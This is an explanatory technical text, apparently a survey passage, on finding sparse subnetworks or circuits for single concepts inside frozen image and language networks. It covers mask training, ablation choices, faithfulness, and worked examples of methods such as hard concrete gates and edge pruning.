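# Finding sparse paths for single concepts inside frozen pretrained networks

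## What does it mean to look for one concept's path in a finished network?

An artificial neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations, and training sets the numbers they use. After training, a network may recognise a thousand kinds of object or continue almost any sentence. Researchers often ask which of its parts matter for one concept, such as crocodiles or the agreement between a verb and its subject. One way to find out is to leave the trained numbers unchanged, switch parts off, and look for a small remainder that still handles the concept. Any such remainder is a subnetwork. A subnetwork found for one concept is called a concept path, or a circuit in much of the literature, and it is usually a branching graph rather than a single chain.

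The arithmetic runs in layers. An image network starts from a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each point in a photograph. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed, simple function. The result is the unit's activation. The next layer does the same with the activations of the first, and so on to the last layer, which holds one score for each possible answer. To freeze a network is to hold every weight at its trained value. A mask then attaches a second number to each weight, 1 for "keep" and 0 for "remove", so that unit *j* computes the sum

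y_j = Σ_i m_ji · w_ji · x_i

where the x_i are its inputs, the w_ji its weights and the m_ji the mask entries. Take a unit with weights 0.5, −1 and 2 and inputs 2, 1 and 1. Its full sum is 1 − 1 + 2 = 2. A mask that removes the middle weight gives 1 + 2 = 3. No weight has changed, yet the unit now computes something different, and the sum has gone up, because the missing weight was holding it down.

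A network with three weights has eight possible masks, and a network with *m* weights has 2^m. A pretrained network has far too many to try one by one, so researchers either score the parts or train the mask itself.

### What counts as a concept

In practice, a set of inputs and a measurement define the concept. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) start from a "concept dataset", a collection of inputs that share the concept. For image networks, they treat each class in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, as one concept and measure whether the masked network still gives the right label. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) use a smaller concept, the feature that a single unit in an image network detects. They measure the unit's activation, so the concept need not have a name.

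Work on language models, which predict the next word or word-piece (token) of a text, has used other kinds of concepts. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) looks for subnetworks that capture linguistic properties. Lepori and colleagues searched a small language model for subject–verb agreement, and Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, applied the same method to larger models. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example of a stored fact, where the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traces one part of word meaning, the difference between living and lifeless things.

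The parts of the network a researcher finds also depend on which inputs are compared. In the Colosseum example, copying in activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts that deal with the landmark and the recall of its location. Copying from an Italian version of the sentence identifies where the model represents the language. Copying between prompts with "in the city of" and "in the country of" identifies the parts that select which attribute to recall. The parts found may be quite different, even though all three experiments use the same fact. Similarly, Anani and colleagues warn that a path found with photographs of crocodiles on land may do badly on crocodiles in water.

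### Which parts to keep

The finest-grained option is to mask individual weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, defend this choice by arguing that units are little more than wires. Two functions can pass through the same unit but depend on different weights leading into it, and a mask over units would miss the difference. However, a mask over weights is harder to interpret. Chang and Bergen found that 0.17% of the weights in Pythia 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, suffice for a very simple kind of prediction (excluding the weights that encode and decode tokens). That is still on the order of a million weights. They call the result a subnetwork rather than a circuit, because it is not guaranteed to consist of particular components that carry out intermediate steps.

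Larger parts of a network are easier to inspect. In image networks, a filter slides over the picture and produces a channel, a map of where its pattern occurs. A researcher can collect the images that activate a channel most strongly and see, for instance, that one channel in the crocodile path responds to teeth. Hamblin and colleagues mask kernels, the small grids of weights that connect one channel to another, and draw them as the edges of a diagram. For one feature in AlexNet, an early image network, they could keep just 13 of the 12,864 upstream kernels, few enough to draw on a page, and still get activations that correlated highly with the original ones.

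Most current language models are transformers. Their usual nodes are attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, counted between 234 and 1,188 such nodes in the models they studied. Splitting the MLP blocks into single neurons raised the count to between 229,376 and 350,208. The list of heads and blocks is short enough for a person to inspect, but each head or block may do many jobs at once.

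Edges show which nodes feed into which. Removing a node affects every later node that reads from it, while removing an edge cuts the connection to just one of them. Researchers can therefore test whether part A affects the answer directly or only through part B. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates the search over edges. Its method starts at the output, tests the edges leading into it, and then works backwards through the nodes at the other end. Testing each complete route from input to output would go further, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers.

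Sparsity is the share of parts removed, so a sparsity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which parts the researchers counted. A path with 10% of a model's attention heads and MLP blocks differs from a path with 10% of its weights. Li and Subramani count each attention head as one node and each MLP block as one node, even though an MLP block has thousands of neurons.

### What it means to remove a part

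To remove a weight, a researcher multiplies it by zero, which deletes the connection. Removing a unit, a head or an edge is less obvious, because the later layers still take some activation as input and the researcher has to decide what to put there. Removing a component is called ablation, and there are three common kinds.

- **Zero ablation** replaces the activation with zeros.
- **Mean ablation** replaces it with its average over some set of inputs.
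- **Resample ablation**, also called patching, replaces it with the value it takes on another input.

Consider the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which a language model should continue with "Mary". Zero ablation of a head removes everything the head contributes, including what it does for English text in general. Replacing the head's output with its average over many sentences of the same form keeps what those sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next, and removes the information about which name. Replacing it with its value on "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for" has a similar effect. A path tested with zero ablation must therefore account for the whole prediction, while a path tested with either replacement only has to supply what distinguishes this sentence from others of its form, because the rest of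 the network can still handle generic grammar.

Researchers have not settled on one kind of ablation. Setting a unit to zero gives it an arbitrary value that it may never take in normal use. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* reports an argument by Chan and colleagues that means have the same defect and that only values from real inputs keep the network near its ordinary states. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) concedes several objections to mean ablation but uses it anyway, partly because it gives more complete circuits than patching. Miller and colleagues tested published language-model circuits and found that small changes to the ablation method often changed the circuits' scores a great deal. They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task.

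### Sufficient and necessary

A path is sufficient if the network can still do the task with everything else ablated, and necessary if the network fails when the path is ablated. The two properties are easily confused, but a network of three units shows the difference. Suppose unit C is active whenever A or B is active, and a picture of a crocodile activates both. If only B is ablated, C is still active, so A is sufficient. If only A is ablated, C is also still active, so A is not necessary. The same holds for B.

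A search of this circuit can keep either A or B, depending on which it tries removing first. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a greedy search that tries removing parts one at a time and discards each part whose removal doesn't change the output. If the search starts with A, the output doesn't change, so it discards A. Removing B would then break the output, so it keeps B. If the search starts with B, it discards B and keeps A. Both results pass a test of sufficiency. When C instead needs both A and B, each is necessary but neither is sufficient.

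The first case occurs in real trained networks. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which normally do little but take over when a researcher ablates the head that usually performs the task. The backup usually compensates only in part. In one study it made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original head still looked important, but less important than it was.

Tests of necessity have a difficulty of their own, because removing almost any large set of parts does some damage. Li and Subramani therefore compare the path with a random set of other parts of the same size and type:

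necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the path) / accuracy of the full network

A positive value means that removing the path does more damage than removing an equal amount of the network elsewhere. Chang and Bergen ran both kinds of test and found that their subnetwork produces its simple predictions on its own. Removing it leaves the full model repeating one frequent token, while removing a random subnetwork of equal size has almost no effect.

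### Accuracy is not faithfulness

Task accuracy is how often the masked network gives the correct label. Faithfulness is how closely the masked network reproduces the full network, including its mistakes. For the sentence about John and Mary, researchers commonly measure faithfulness as the share of the full model's preference for "Mary" over "John" that remains when they ablate everything outside the path. Hamblin and colleagues use the correlation between a unit's original activations and its activations in the pruned network.

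A path can do very well on the first measure and badly on the second. The full network that Anani and colleagues studied, a ResNet-101, classified 78% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Their paths, one per class, classified 95% correctly with about a third of the channels. On ImageNet-A, a harder set of images, the network was right 7% of the time and the paths 94%, so the paths are plainly not copying what the network does. The test may explain part of the gap, because it shows each path only images of its own class. A crocodile path that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100%. Anani and colleagues credit the removal of misleading and competing features. They may well be right, but that would still mean the paths correct the network's mistakes.

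Chang and Bergen did something similar deliberately. They trained masks to imitate bigram prediction, which guesses the next token from the current one alone. Their best subnetwork of Pythia 1B matched the bigram model much more closely than the full model did. Its surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each token is, had a correlation of 0.987 with the bigram model's, compared with 0.632 for the full model.

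### From shrinking networks to explaining them

The technique began as a way to save resources. Researchers have pruned networks since at least 1990, when LeCun, Denker and Solla published *Optimal Brain Damage*, and pruning usually alternates between removing weights and retraining the rest. Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018), in *Piggyback*, had another kind of economy in mind. A network retrained for a new task tends to lose the old one, so engineers end up storing a separate network for each. Mallya and colleagues asked whether the weights needed to change at all. They took image networks trained on ImageNet, froze them, and learned one mask per new task, along with a new final layer to name the new classes. A mask takes 1 bit per weight where the weight itself takes 32, so each task adds about 3% to the storage. The results for VGG-16, a standard image network, were these:

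| New task | Error, new final layer only | Error, with mask | Error, whole network retrained | Weights the mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 36.5% | 21.0% | 21.3% | 14.1% |
| Car models | 54.7% | 11.9% | 12.5% | 17.0% |
| Flowers | 20.0% | 7.2% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| Painters | 49.5% | 29.9% | 29.8% | 34.1% |
| Sketches | 58.5% | 22.7% | 23.5% | 27.2% |

Deleting weights did as well as retraining them. One network with its masks took 621 MB, compared with 3,222 MB for six separate networks. In deeper networks, the masks did somewhat worse than retraining, by about four points on the paintings for a ResNet-50.

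These masks keep between 66% and 95% of the weights, so none of them is a small path. They also gave the network a new ability rather than uncovering one it already had. On car models, the mask cut the error from 55% to 12%. Choosing which weights to delete is therefore a powerful form of training in itself, and it works to some extent even on a network with random weights.

Csordás and colleagues used the same tool to explain what a network had learned. They trained masks on one part of what it could already do, with a penalty for every weight kept, so that only the weights needed for that part should remain. They also inverted the masks to remove only the selected weights. In one experiment, a recurrent network, which processes its input in repeated steps, learned to add two separate pairs of numbers. With the mask for the first pair, the network scored 100% accuracy on that pair and 1%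 on the second, the same as guessing. With the inverted mask, it scored 2% on the first pair and 100% on the second.

This is the ideal case, in which one set of weights does one job alone, and removing those weights destroys that job but leaves the other intact. If concepts in large networks had paths like this, a researcher could see how the network recognises a crocodile, check what evidence it uses, and perhaps repair or delete one concept without affecting the rest. But both jobs in the experiment were addition. The network had learned the same operation twice, in separate weights, apparently because each job had its own inputs and outputs. So even when a network's weights separate cleanly by job, the divisions need not match our concepts.

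There are three reasons to doubt that the hope holds in general. The first is that the search may create a path that the network doesn't already use. Mallya and colleagues' masks produced abilities that the original networks lacked, and a search for crocodiles might do the same on a smaller scale, building a crocodile detector from weights that the intact network uses in some other way.

A network may also have backup paths for a concept, and a search can return one path without revealing the others. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* checks for backups by deleting the circuit it found and searching again. The second search found no strong compact replacement, but the paper notes that it could have missed a backup spread over many more edges.

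Finally, the path for one concept may also be largely the path for others. Li and Subramani report that, at the level of attention heads and MLP blocks, removing one task's circuit damages a second task about as much as removing the second task's own circuit does.

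## How is a path learned while the weights stay fixed?

A search for a concept path has two goals that pull against each other. The masked network should still handle the concept, and the mask should keep few parts. Most methods that train a mask for this purpose combine the two goals into one number, the objective, and look for the mask that makes it smallest:

objective = L(m) + λ · Σ_i m_i

The loss L(m) measures how badly the masked network does on the concept's inputs. The sum counts the parts that the mask keeps, since each m_i is 1 or 0. λ (lambda) is the penalty for keeping one part, in units of loss. In the best mask, removing any one of the remaining parts would raise the loss by at least λ.

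*Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) used this objective to shrink networks during training, changing the weights and the mask together, but in a frozen network only the mask can change.

### A worked example with three units

Take a tiny network that decides whether a picture contains a crocodile. Units A and B have an activation of 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Unit C has an activation of 1 on every picture. The output unit computes

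y = 2 · m_A · A + 2 · m_B · B − m_C · C − 0.5

where the −0.5 is a constant, the bias, that always stays. The sigmoid function σ(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−y)) turns y into a probability that there is a crocodile. It rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when y is 0. The loss is the mean cross-entropy: take the probability that the network gives to the right answer, take minus its natural logarithm, and average over the pictures.

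Suppose there are two pictures, one with a crocodile and one without. With all three units, y is 2.5 on the first and −1.5 on the second. The network assigns probabilities of 0.92 and 0.82 to the right answers, so the mean cross-entropy is 0.140. The table shows the results for every mask, with the smallest objective for each sparsity penalty in bold.

| Units kept | y with crocodile | y without | Loss | Objective, λ = 0.05 | Objective, λ = 0.2 | Objective, λ = 0.5 |
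|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.140 | **0.290** | 0.740 | 1.640 |
| A and B | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.252 | 0.352 | 0.652 | 1.252 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.338 | 0.438 | 0.738 | 1.338 |
| A alone, or B alone | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.338 | 0.388 | **0.538** | 0.838 |
| C alone | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.951 | 1.001 | 1.151 | 1.451 |
| None | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.724 | 0.724 | 0.724 | **0.724** |

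Below a sparsity penalty of about 0.099, the best mask keeps all three units. Between about 0.099 and 0.386, it keeps either A or B, which tie on the objective. Above 0.386, it keeps nothing, and the network outputs "no crocodile" for every picture.

The mask that keeps both A and B is never the best, because it beats the full network only when λ is above 0.112 and beats A alone only when λ is below 0.086. So if a researcher raises λ gradually, the path shrinks from three units directly to one.

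Accuracy doesn't reflect most of the effect of removing units. The network labels both pictures correctly with all three units, with A alone, or with B alone. But with A alone, its probability for the crocodile falls from 92% to 82%. If the objective counted wrong labels instead of using cross-entropy, even a tiny penalty per unit would cut the path to a single unit.

How much unit C matters also depends on which other units the mask keeps. Removing C raises the loss by 0.112 if the mask keeps both A and B, but doesn't change the loss if it keeps only one of them.

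### Why zeros and ones give no gradient

A real network has too many possible masks to compare them all, so researchers use gradient descent, the same method that trained the weights. It computes the slope of the loss with respect to each trainable number (the gradient) and changes each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

A mask entry is either 0 or 1, so it can't be adjusted in small steps. Putting a trainable number behind it, the mask logit ℓ, and keeping the part whenever ℓ is above zero leaves the problem as intractable as it was, as Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019) point out in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*. If ℓ moves from 0.30 to 0.31, the mask entry is still 1 and the loss is unchanged, so the slope is zero. Where ℓ crosses zero, the loss jumps and has no slope at all. Each of the methods below replaces the missing slope with something usable.

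### Ignoring the step

Mallya and colleagues keep the hard step when they run the network and ignore it when they compute slopes. For the weight from unit *i* to unit *j*, the slope of the loss with respect to the mask entry is

∂L/∂m_ji = ∂L/∂y_j · w_ji · x_i

This slope exists because m_ji enters the formula as an ordinary number that could take any value, although it is currently 0 or 1. Mallya and colleagues then use this slope to update the mask logit, as though the logit and the mask entry were the same variable. This trick is usually called the straight-through estimator.

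Mallya and colleagues start every mask logit at 0.01 and remove a weight when its logit falls below 0.005. The initial step size is 0.0001, so removing a weight takes about fifty steps in the same direction. In the formula, the slope is proportional to the weight, and weights are typically larger in some layers than in others, so the logits in different layers would move at very different speeds. They got the best results with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each logit separately.

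Their method has no penalty λ for keeping weights. It removes a weight only if the gradients suggest that doing so would improve performance on the new task, which probably explains why their masks kept most of the weights.

Louizos and colleagues object that the straight-through gradient is biased because it leaves out a function the network applies. Csordás and colleagues, who use the same method, answer that the errors at least don't build up. The masks act directly on the weights, so any route the gradient takes back to a mask logit passes through only one such approximation.

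The three units show another way the method can go wrong. Suppose we add a penalty of λ = 0.2 for each unit kept and start all three mask logits at the same value. With every unit kept, the value estimated from the slopes is 0.076 for A and for B, and 0.053 for C. All three estimates are below the penalty, so all three logits fall, and C is removed first. A and B have identical slopes, so they are removed at the same step. The estimated value of each then rises to 0.62, and both come back. They keep switching on and off together, so the search never reaches the best mask, which keeps just one of them. Two parts of a real network are rarely so exactly alike, but the example shows that a slope measured at one mask can be a poor guide to the next.

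### Drawing masks at random

Csordás and colleagues treat the mask as a set of biased coins. Each weight has a mask logit ℓ_i, and at every training step the search keeps the weight with probability σ(ℓ_i). All logits start at a value that gives a probability of 0.9. The search draws the coin by adding random noise to the logit:

s_i = σ((ℓ_i − log(log U_1 / log U_2)) / τ)

U_1 and U_2 are random numbers between 0 and 1. The mask entry is 1 if s_i is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The temperature τ changes how smooth s_i is, but Csordás and colleagues prove that the chance of keeping the weight is σ(ℓ_i) for any τ, and they set τ to 1. The network runs with the binary entry, but training uses the slope of the smooth s_i through the straight-through trick.

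They chose not to multiply the weights by s_i itself, which would have avoided the step, because a mask entry of 0.3 shrinks a weight instead of keeping or removing it. Enough changes of that kind would amount to a different network. But binary draws are noisy, and a single draw gives little information about any one weight, so they usually split each batch of inputs into four to eight groups and give each group its own mask.

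Their penalty also differs from the standard objective in that it sums the logits themselves, so it pushes a weight's logit down equally hard whether the weight's probability of staying is 99% or 1%. A penalty on the expected number of weights kept pushes hardest at a probability of 50% and hardly at all near 0% or 100%. The strength of their penalty is therefore not the amount each kept weight adds to the loss, and the arithmetic of the three-unit example doesn't apply to it.

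At the end, the search keeps every weight whose probability is above 0.5. In most of the experiments this cut-off changed little, because nearly all the probabilities had moved close to 0 or 1. The cut-off can fail when several parts can replace one another. In the three-unit network at λ = 0.3, the best mask keeps either A or B, but not both. While the two have equal probabilities, the best the search can do is keep each with a probability of 0.29, and a cut-off of 0.5 would then remove both. Random draws will eventually make one more likely to be kept than the other, if the search runs long enough.

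Csordás and colleagues had a similar problem with SCAN, a set of simple commands for a network to translate into actions. The network's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, were much larger than its 13-word vocabulary needed. Many different sets of weights could carry the same information, so the search drew each set only rarely, and the final cut-off removed the whole layer. They solved the problem by using smaller embeddings, but this changes the network, so it doesn't help someone who wants to study a finished one.

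### Gates that close completely

Louizos and colleagues wanted a mask entry that changes smoothly but can still be exactly 0 or exactly 1. Their solution is the hard concrete distribution. It draws each mask entry, or gate, in four steps:

1. Draw *u*, a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = σ((log(u / (1 − u)) + ℓ) / β).
3. Stretch the result: s̄ = 1.2 · s − 0.1.
4. Clip it: z = min(1, max(0, s̄)).

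A higher mask logit ℓ makes larger values more likely, and a lower temperature β pushes values towards 0 and 1. After step 2, *s* always lies strictly between 0 and 1, so a gate that used *s* directly could never close completely. Stretching widens the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and clipping then sets values below 0 to exactly 0 and values above 1 to exactly 1.

With ℓ = 0 and β = 0.5, a draw of *u* = 0.2 gives *s* = 0.059, a stretched value of −0.03 and a gate of 0. If *u* is 0.6, the gate is 0.73. If *u* is 0.9, the stretched value is 1.09 and the gate is 1. Over many draws, the gate is exactly 0 about 23% of the time, exactly 1 about 23% of the time, and between 0 and 1 otherwise.

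The noise allows a closed gate to reopen. A gate at exactly 0 has zero slope, so without noise its mask logit would get no signal to change. When noise is added, some draws fall between 0 and 1, where the slope is nonzero, and training can raise the logit if that lowers the loss.

The other half of the objective, the number of parts kept, becomes smooth as well. Whether a gate is open on a particular draw is a yes-or-no matter, but the probability that it is open changes gradually with the logit:

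expected number kept = Σ_i σ(ℓ_i − β · log(0.1 / 1.1))

With β = 0.5, the second term adds about 1.2 to each logit. A gate with ℓ = 0 is open 77% of the time, so it counts as 0.77 of a part, and a gate with ℓ = −3 counts as 0.14. The search minimises the average loss over the random draws plus λ times this sum.

*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* applies hard concrete masks to BERT, a language model, while keeping its weights frozen. It also trains a final layer that turns BERT's activations into labels such as "noun" or "verb", so some of the combined system's ability may come from that layer rather than the mask. The sparsity penalty λ stays at zero for the first quarter of training, rises steadily over the next half and then stays at its maximum, so the search fits the task before it is pushed to keep fewer weights.

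One gate can also control a whole group of weights, as Louizos and colleagues note. *Low-Complexity Probing* varies the group size, from one gate per weight to one gate for each of BERT's 72 large weight matrices.

To get the final gates, Louizos and colleagues drop the noise and compute min(1, max(0, 1.2 · σ(ℓ) − 0.1)), which can be a fraction. Fractional gates do no harm when the weights are training too, but in a frozen network a gate of 0.5 halves a weight that was supposed to stay fixed. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) therefore use a cut-off to round each gate to 0 or 1.

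### Sharpening a smooth mask

Savarese and colleagues object to all random masks because the same input can produce very different outputs from one pass to the next, and the slopes are noisy. The final network, which has one fixed mask, also differs from the networks used during the search. They cite *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), in which hard concrete masks could not make a residual network, a common kind of image network, sparse without reducing its accuracy to chance.

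Their alternative, continuous sparsification, uses no random numbers. Each mask entry is

m_i = σ(β · ℓ_i)

and β grows during training. Suppose a mask logit is 0.05. When β is 1, the mask entry is 0.51, and the search can still move it easily in either direction. When β reaches 14, the same logit gives 0.67. When β reaches 200, it gives 0.99995, and a logit of −0.05 gives 0.00005. By then the smooth curve is almost a step. At the end, the search keeps every part whose logit is above zero.

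Early in training, mask entries can stay between 0 and 1. In the three-unit network, entries of 0.5 on both A and B give exactly the same outputs and penalty as A alone. As β rises, these intermediate values become unavailable, and each entry has to move toward 0 or 1. The curve also gets steeper, which shrinks its slope everywhere except at logits very close to zero, so an entry that has moved to 0 or 1 is hard to move back. Savarese and colleagues run the search in several rounds and reset β to 1 at the start of each, so that more weights can be removed.

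Savarese and colleagues trained the weights along with the mask. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) applied the same method to frozen networks, raising β to 200 over 90 passes through the data. They chose it because Savarese and colleagues had found that it beat random masks in sparsity and performance. That comparison is weaker evidence for frozen networks, where the remaining weights can't adjust to make up for a badly chosen mask.

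Values of the sparsity penalty λ are hard to compare between papers. Lepori and colleagues used λ = 0.00000001 and *Low-Complexity Probing* used λ = 1, but the second penalty applies to the share of parts kept rather than their number. With one gate for each of the roughly 42 million weights in BERT's large matrices, λ = 1 works out to about 0.000000024 per weight, only about twice the value Lepori and colleagues used.

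### Masks on edges

The methods so far amount to zero ablation. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, mask the edges of a language model and use resample ablation instead. They pair each sentence with a corrupted version, for instance one with a different name, and run the full model on both. Node *i* then receives

input to i = Σ_j [ z_ji · y_j + (1 − z_ji) · ỹ_j ]

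where y_j is the output of node *j* in the masked network and ỹ_j is its output on the corrupted sentence. A mask entry of 1 passes on the real signal, 0 passes on the corrupted one, and anything in between passes on a mixture. The mask entries themselves are hard concrete gates. (In the formula that Bhaskar and colleagues print, β divides only the random term, so the same mask logit gives slightly different gates.)

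A transformer normally adds the outputs of all earlier nodes into one running total. A mask on edges must treat each output separately for each later node that receives it, so Bhaskar and colleagues store the outputs as a list. This uses more memory, but the search can then cut the connection from one node to a particular later node and keep the first node's other connections.

*Low-Complexity Probing* and Csordás and colleagues train their masks to give the right labels, so a mask that corrects one of the network's mistakes lowers the loss. Bhaskar and colleagues instead use the KL divergence to measure how far the masked model's next-token probabilities are from the full model's, so correcting a mistake raises the loss. Their loss therefore rewards faithfulness to the full model, which is a good reason to prefer it for studying what the network itself does.

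They also replace the fixed price with a target. If *s* is the current sparsity of edges and *t* the target, the penalty is

λ_1 · (t − s) + λ_2 · (t − s)²

The search adjusts λ_1 and λ_2 to increase the penalty, so the pressure to remove edges grows as long as the mask keeps too many. In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model, the target share of edges to remove rises from zero over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. The mask usually ends up slightly short of the target, so some runs use a target above 100%, which no mask can reach. Continuous sparsification has no such control, so a researcher who wants a path of a certain size has to try different settings until one produces it.

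Bhaskar and colleagues had trouble reaching high sparsity with edge masks alone, so they added a second set of gates, one per node. An edge counts as present only if its own gate and its source node's gate are both open, so closing one node gate removes all of that node's outgoing edges.

### One search from start to finish

A complete search with hard concrete masks goes like this:

1. Collect inputs for the concept and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
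2. Freeze every weight. Attach a mask logit to each part, high enough that the mask keeps nearly everything at first.
3. Take a batch of training inputs and draw a mask from the current logits.
4. Run the masked network on the batch. Compute the loss and add λ times the expected number of parts kept.
5. Compute the slope of this total with respect to each mask logit, and move each logit a small step downhill. Leave the weights alone.
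6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 thousands of times, raising λ from zero to its full value along the way.
7. Binarise the mask: set each entry to 1 if it is above a cut-off and to 0 if it isn't.
8. Run the network with this fixed mask on the test set. Report how well it does and how many parts it keeps.

The starting values in step 2 and the choice of λ can both affect which path is found. Csordás and colleagues warn that too weak a penalty leaves unnecessary weights in the mask, which makes two tasks seem to share more than they do, and that too strong a penalty removes weights the task needs. To set the penalty, they first train a mask on everything the network can do and raise the penalty until performance starts to drop. Then they lower it until the masked network has recovered, for example to 95% of its original performance, and use that setting for the separate tasks.

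Lepori and colleagues tried up to 24 combinations of settings for each network and task, using about 2,400 GPU hours in all. Among the masks that reached 90% accuracy, they chose the settings whose masks best separated one skill from another on validation data. They were testing whether networks separate such skills, so this choice favours a positive result.

Binarising can undo part of what training achieved if many gates are still half open. Bhaskar and colleagues derive the cut-off from the gates themselves. They take the average of all the gates as the share of parts to keep, then find the cut-off that keeps that share, which is usually between 0.2 and 0.8. The test has to use the binary mask, because a good score for the soft mask is weak evidence about the path that the researcher will report.

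The test inputs must also be new. Bhaskar and colleagues note that earlier circuit searches measured success on the same examples used to find the circuit. For sentences like the one about John and Mary, their own search used 200 examples for training, another 200 for validation and 36,084 for testing.

Even a test on new inputs can't show where an ability came from. Kumon and Yanaka trained a small network to translate English into Japanese, using training sentences in which a phrase like "on the table" described only the direct object, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam." They then tested it on sentences where such a phrase describes the indirect object, like "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat." The full network translated 47% of these exactly right. Kumon and Yanaka trained a mask on some of the new sentences and tested it on the rest, and the masked network got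 91%. So the mask hadn't just memorised its training sentences. But all of those sentences had the new construction, so the score doesn't show whether the mask revealed an ability that the rest of the network was obstructing or learned one from the new examples.

### Learning a mask or ranking the parts

The main alternative is to score every part of the network and keep the highest-scoring parts. The oldest score is the size of the weight. It may work for shrinking a network, but it can't find a concept path, because the largest weights are the same whether the concept is crocodiles or cars.

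A better score measures how much removing a part hurts the network's performance on the concept. In the three-unit network, removing A or B alone raises the loss by 0.198, and removing C alone raises it by 0.112. If a researcher discarded every part that scored below 0.2, all three units would be removed and accuracy would fall to 50%. Each score was correct, but it measured the effect of removing one unit while the other two stayed in place.

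A greedy search avoids this by measuring again after each removal. It first removes A, which raises the error by 0.198. Removing B would now raise the error by 0.614, so B stays. Removing C doesn't raise it at all, so C goes. Only B remains, which is also the best mask at λ = 0.2. ACDC, the automated search over edges described earlier, works this way. However, the number of steps grows with the number of edges, and Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights.

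Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores at once from the slopes of the full model. In the three-unit network, the slope underestimates how much removing A raises the loss (0.076 instead of 0.198) because the loss curves upwards as A fades out. EAP keeps a chosen number of top-scoring edges instead of applying a cut-off, so such an error matters only if it changes the edges' ranking. But like any scores computed only once, EAP's scores don't account for how the value of one part depends on the others.

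Ranking does have advantages in speed and flexibility. On 200 examples, EAP took 21 seconds, the learned edge masks took 46 minutes, and ACDC took more than five hours. Researchers can also get paths of every size from one set of scores by keeping more or fewer parts, while a learned mask usually needs a new run for each size.

A learned mask accounts for how parts work together, because the search evaluates them together at every step. But the search also fits thousands or millions of logits to the researcher's examples, so a mask can create something new more easily than a ranking, which only measures parts of the existing network. Mallya and colleagues' masks did this for models of car.

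## What paths have been found for image classes and visual features?

Researchers first looked for paths in image networks one photograph at a time. Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, attached a gate to each channel of a frozen network and adjusted the gates to a single image. Their method, distillation guided routing, minimises

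objective = L(gated output, full output) + λ · Σ_k g_k, with each g_k ≥ 0

The gate g_k multiplies the activations of channel *k*. L measures how far the gated network's prediction is from the full network's, so the gates learn to reproduce the full network's answer even when that answer is wrong. Since a gate can take any value from zero upwards, the search needs none of the workarounds for binary masks. But a gate can also weaken a channel instead of removing it, and the objective allows gates above 1, such as 1.7, which would strengthen the channel.

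The gate values from all the layers, joined into one list, describe the path for one image. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on these lists to detect adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. They report a high success rate, which suggests that the gates reflect both the network's answer and something about how it reached that answer.

In *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yu, Qin and Chen (2018) looked for one path per class in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They ranked the filters instead of training a mask. For example, a filter's score for cats is its average activation on cat pictures multiplied by how steeply the network's cat score changes with that activation. In each of the last six convolutional layers, they kept the 52 highest-scoring of the 512 filters. They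 left the earlier layers whole because the filters there detect colours and edges that every class needs. On average, a path responded to 98.6% of the pictures of its own class and to 11.0% of the others.

Because nine in ten test pictures belong to other classes, a false-alarm rate of 11% means that about half of a path's detections are wrong. Among 1,000 pictures that include 100 cats, a path with these average rates would respond to about 99 of the cats and 99 other pictures.

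### Paths through silent units

Distillation guided routing can remove about 87% of VGG-16 and keep its prediction for an image. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) accept that such paths give the right output, but object that some of the units in them may have played no part in the full network's response.

The networks they study pass each unit's sum through a function called ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. A unit with an activation of zero is dead for that image and contributes nothing to the answer. But it may be dead only because another unit is holding it down. Suppose A and B both have an activation of 1, and

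D = ReLU(A − 2B)

y = B + D

In the full network, D is 0 and B produces the whole output of 1. If a search removes B, D rises to 1 and the output is still 1. A path made of A and D therefore reproduces the output perfectly, even though D is inactive in the full network. If the search may keep two units, its objective does not favor a path that contains B over this one.

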